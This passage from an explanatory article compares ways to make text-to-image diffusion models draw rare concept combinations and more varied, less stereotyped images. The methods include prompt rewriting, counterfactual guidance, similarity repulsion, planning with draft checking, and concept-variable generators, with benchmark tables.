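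The generator itself does not change, so the prompt "a cow on sand" needs the same help every time. Success also depends on how well the language model identifies which things conflict. Huberman and colleagues traced 63% of the failures to a poor choice of substitute prompt and 33% to things the generator could not draw, such as an empty swimming pool.

Rewriting the prompt can also add variety where the original leaves something open. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) reports that rewriting lowered a stereotype index for "a photo of a felon" from 0.77 to 0.33. For occupations, the settings became more varied, but biases in the identity of the people remained.

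### Subtracting the ordinary octopus

Other methods change the calculation at each denoising step. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, compare the predictions for a rare prompt, such as "a hairy octopus", and a common one, such as "an octopus". They add the difference to ordinary guidance:

ε̂(∅) + w · [ε̂(rare) − ε̂(∅)] + r · [ε̂(rare) − ε̂(common)]

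The new bracket is what "hairy" adds to the prediction, and r sets its strength. Suppose a model draws sand only 40% of the time for "a cow on sand" and 10% of the time for "a cow", and draws pasture otherwise. In the idealized form of guidance, with w = r = 1, the weight for sand is 0.4 × 0.4/0.1 = 1.6 and the weight for pasture is 0.6 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.4. Sand then appears in 1.6/2.0 = 80% of the pictures. If the text encoder gives both prompts the same output, the bracket is zero and the method cannot help.

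A high r distorts the octopus, so the researchers first draw an ordinary octopus, extract its outline, and use the outline to guide most of the denoising steps.

The formula comes from causal theory. Its causal graph has one path from the prompt straight to the image and another that passes through the model's "common knowledge bias". The formula is meant to block the second path, but the network has no separate variable for the bias, so the bias can't be held fixed while the prompt changes. The prediction for "a hairy octopus" still includes it. The method exaggerates a difference between two prompts, which is useful but doesn't isolate a causal effect.

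Two earlier methods rely more heavily on language models. Given the prompt "a bearded apple", R2F finds a common description with the same attribute, such as "a bearded person", and uses it for part of the denoising. RPG has a language model describe each part of the scene and assign it to a region of the image. Jiang, Wang and colleagues argue that R2F can add unwanted human features and that RPG performs poorly when objects overlap.

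They report that their method beats both on RareBench, a set of prompts for unusual objects, but the methods in the main comparison use different base models. The table shows their language-model scores averaged over RareBench's eight categories.

| Method and base model | Base model alone | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| R2F, Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| New method, Stable Diffusion XL | 65.0 | 71.3 |
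| New method, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 79.1 | 88.4 |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 alone scored higher than Stable Diffusion 3.0 with R2F. Still, the new method improved its base models by 6 to 9 points, compared with 1.5 for R2F. RPG averaged 59.7. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the new method's gains were smallest on complex prompts with several objects (from 86 to 88) and on prompts about relations between objects (from 74 to 76.5).

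### Pushing pictures apart

Extra guidance cannot vary attributes that the prompt leaves unspecified, because there is no unusual word to emphasize. In *The Art of Unseeing Ghosts in our Data*, Boddeti describes an approach to stereotypes that generates several pictures at once. At each step, the ordinary prediction moves every picture towards something likely, and an extra term makes the pictures less alike by increasing the determinant of a matrix of their similarities. For two pictures with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k², which rises from 0.19 to 1 as k falls from 0.9 to 0. *DiverseFlow* (2025) uses the same kind of mathematics to get more variety from a small number of samples.

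The method does not require knowing in advance which stereotype the model has, but the measure of similarity determines what kind of variety appears. Ten pictures of an engineer could become less alike in pose, lighting and office and still all show men. The method also has no target rate, so it cannot be relied on to match the share of women in the population or in the profession. Boddeti's slides present the idea without success rates.

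Setting a target requires someone to choose the categories. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) trains a generator to cover categories specified beforehand. It distinguishes the overall balance from the chance that a small batch includes a rare category. If 10% of generated cows stand on sand, a batch of four images has a 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% chance of including at least one. Raising the rate to 20% increases that chance to 59%, though the overall split is still far from even.

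### Planning and checking

Some newer models write a plan before they draw. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,092 scenarios, each with three prompts. One prompt describes the ordinary world. Another changes a rule, for example by making gravity pull sideways, and states what the picture should show. The third gives only the changed rule. The table shows average scores for six of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1, as judged by the vision-language model Qwen3-VL.

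| Model | Ordinary world | Changed rule, result stated | Changed rule only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| BAGEL with reasoning | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The two versions of BAGEL give the best evidence that reasoning helps. Some of the gain may come from the scoring. A model gets zero for a changed rule if it fails the ordinary version of the same scene, and reasoning also improved scores on the ordinary scenes. The closed models from OpenAI and Google did much better than the open ones, but too little is known about them to say why. Both companies have since released newer models.

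In Lei and colleagues' results, the models that scored highest on ordinary scenes also did best on scenes with changed rules. This is evidence against their suggestion that models with a better grasp of the ordinary world can be less able to depart from it.

Gravity is not a spurious correlation, so a model could fail these prompts even if it had learned only genuine causes. A smaller test in the same work, using 113 pairs of concepts that rarely appear together, is closer to the problem of cows on sand. Ten open models scored between 0.80 and 0.90 on these pairs, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 on common pairs. Reasoning raised BAGEL's score on the rare pairs from 0.83 to 0.90. Going by these scores, which another model assigned, the tendency of common pairings to override the prompt has become fairly modest in simple cases like these.

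In *DraCo*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add a visual check. Their version of BAGEL draws a small draft, compares it with the prompt, writes down any corrections, and then draws the full picture. When prompted for a white orange, it first drew an orange-coloured one, then identified the mistake and changed the colour. The method relies on a model often being able to detect errors it makes when drawing.

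On Imagine-Bench, which tests unusual combinations, BAGEL scored 6.20 alone, 6.93 with a written plan and 7.11 with drafts. The written plan accounts for about 80% of the gain. On GenEval++, which has more complicated prompts, the plan lowered the score slightly, from 0.37 to 0.35, while drafts raised it to 0.40. The drafting system also trained on more than 240,000 additional examples, which may explain some of its advantage.

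Checking a draft image against the prompt can correct only what the prompt mentions. If the user asks for "an engineer" and the draft shows a man, there is no mismatch to fix.

### Does every correlation need its own repair?

Defenders of explicit concepts can reply that there will always be another correlation to repair. Balancing a dataset for cows and grass leaves the correlation between nurses and women in place, whereas a model with a separate variable for each concept could handle every combination. Twenty concepts form 190 pairs, and a dataset balanced for one pair may be unbalanced for the rest, so labelling the twenty concepts once seems like much less work than balancing every pair.

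The table compares the remedies with two methods that use labelled concepts. The last column lists the behaviour each could improve in a generator. The entry for balancing follows from the thousand photographs, not from an experiment.

| Approach | Changes the trained model? | What it needs beforehand | What it could improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing or repainting | Yes | The correlated features, and some labels | All three behaviours |
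| Fuller captions | Yes | A captioning model | Overriding |
| Staged prompts | No | A language model that spots the conflict | Overriding |
| Extra guidance | No | The prompt without its unusual part | Overriding |
| Repulsion | No | A measure of similarity | Filling in |
| Drafting and checking | Yes | Examples of corrections | Overriding |
| CoInD | Yes | Concept labels, and independence between concepts | Overriding and spilling over |
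| Generator with a causal graph | Yes | Concept labels and the graph | Spilling over |

The reply is a strong argument against balancing but a weak one against most of the other remedies. Fuller captions can cover anything the captioning model notices. Staged prompts require new work for every request, but a language model does that work in one call, and nobody has to list the correlation beforehand. The model does have to recognize the conflict in each request, and it will miss some.

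Concept methods also require work that grows with the number of concept pairs. CoInD assumes that its concepts are independent in the world, so using it with twenty concepts means accepting that assumption for 190 pairs. To build a causal graph, someone has to decide whether each pair has an arrow and which way it points. Researchers using CelebA have disagreed about gender and smiling. Neither method protects against correlations with features missing from its list of concepts. For example, a generator with variables for the animal and the ground could still link the animal to the weather.

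Systems that learn their concepts from captions, such as ConceptAligner, don't need concept labels or a fixed list of concepts, but they still need data in which the concepts vary separately. If every knight in the data rides a horse, both an ordinary model and a concept model lack examples that separate knights from horses, and photographs of knights on foot would help both.

The case for concept variables is stronger for editing. Staged prompts and planning can help get one picture right, but they don't keep the rest of the scene fixed when the user changes a word. A mask can preserve the background, as it did for the repainted birds, but a working variable for the ground would also let the shadow change with the animal.
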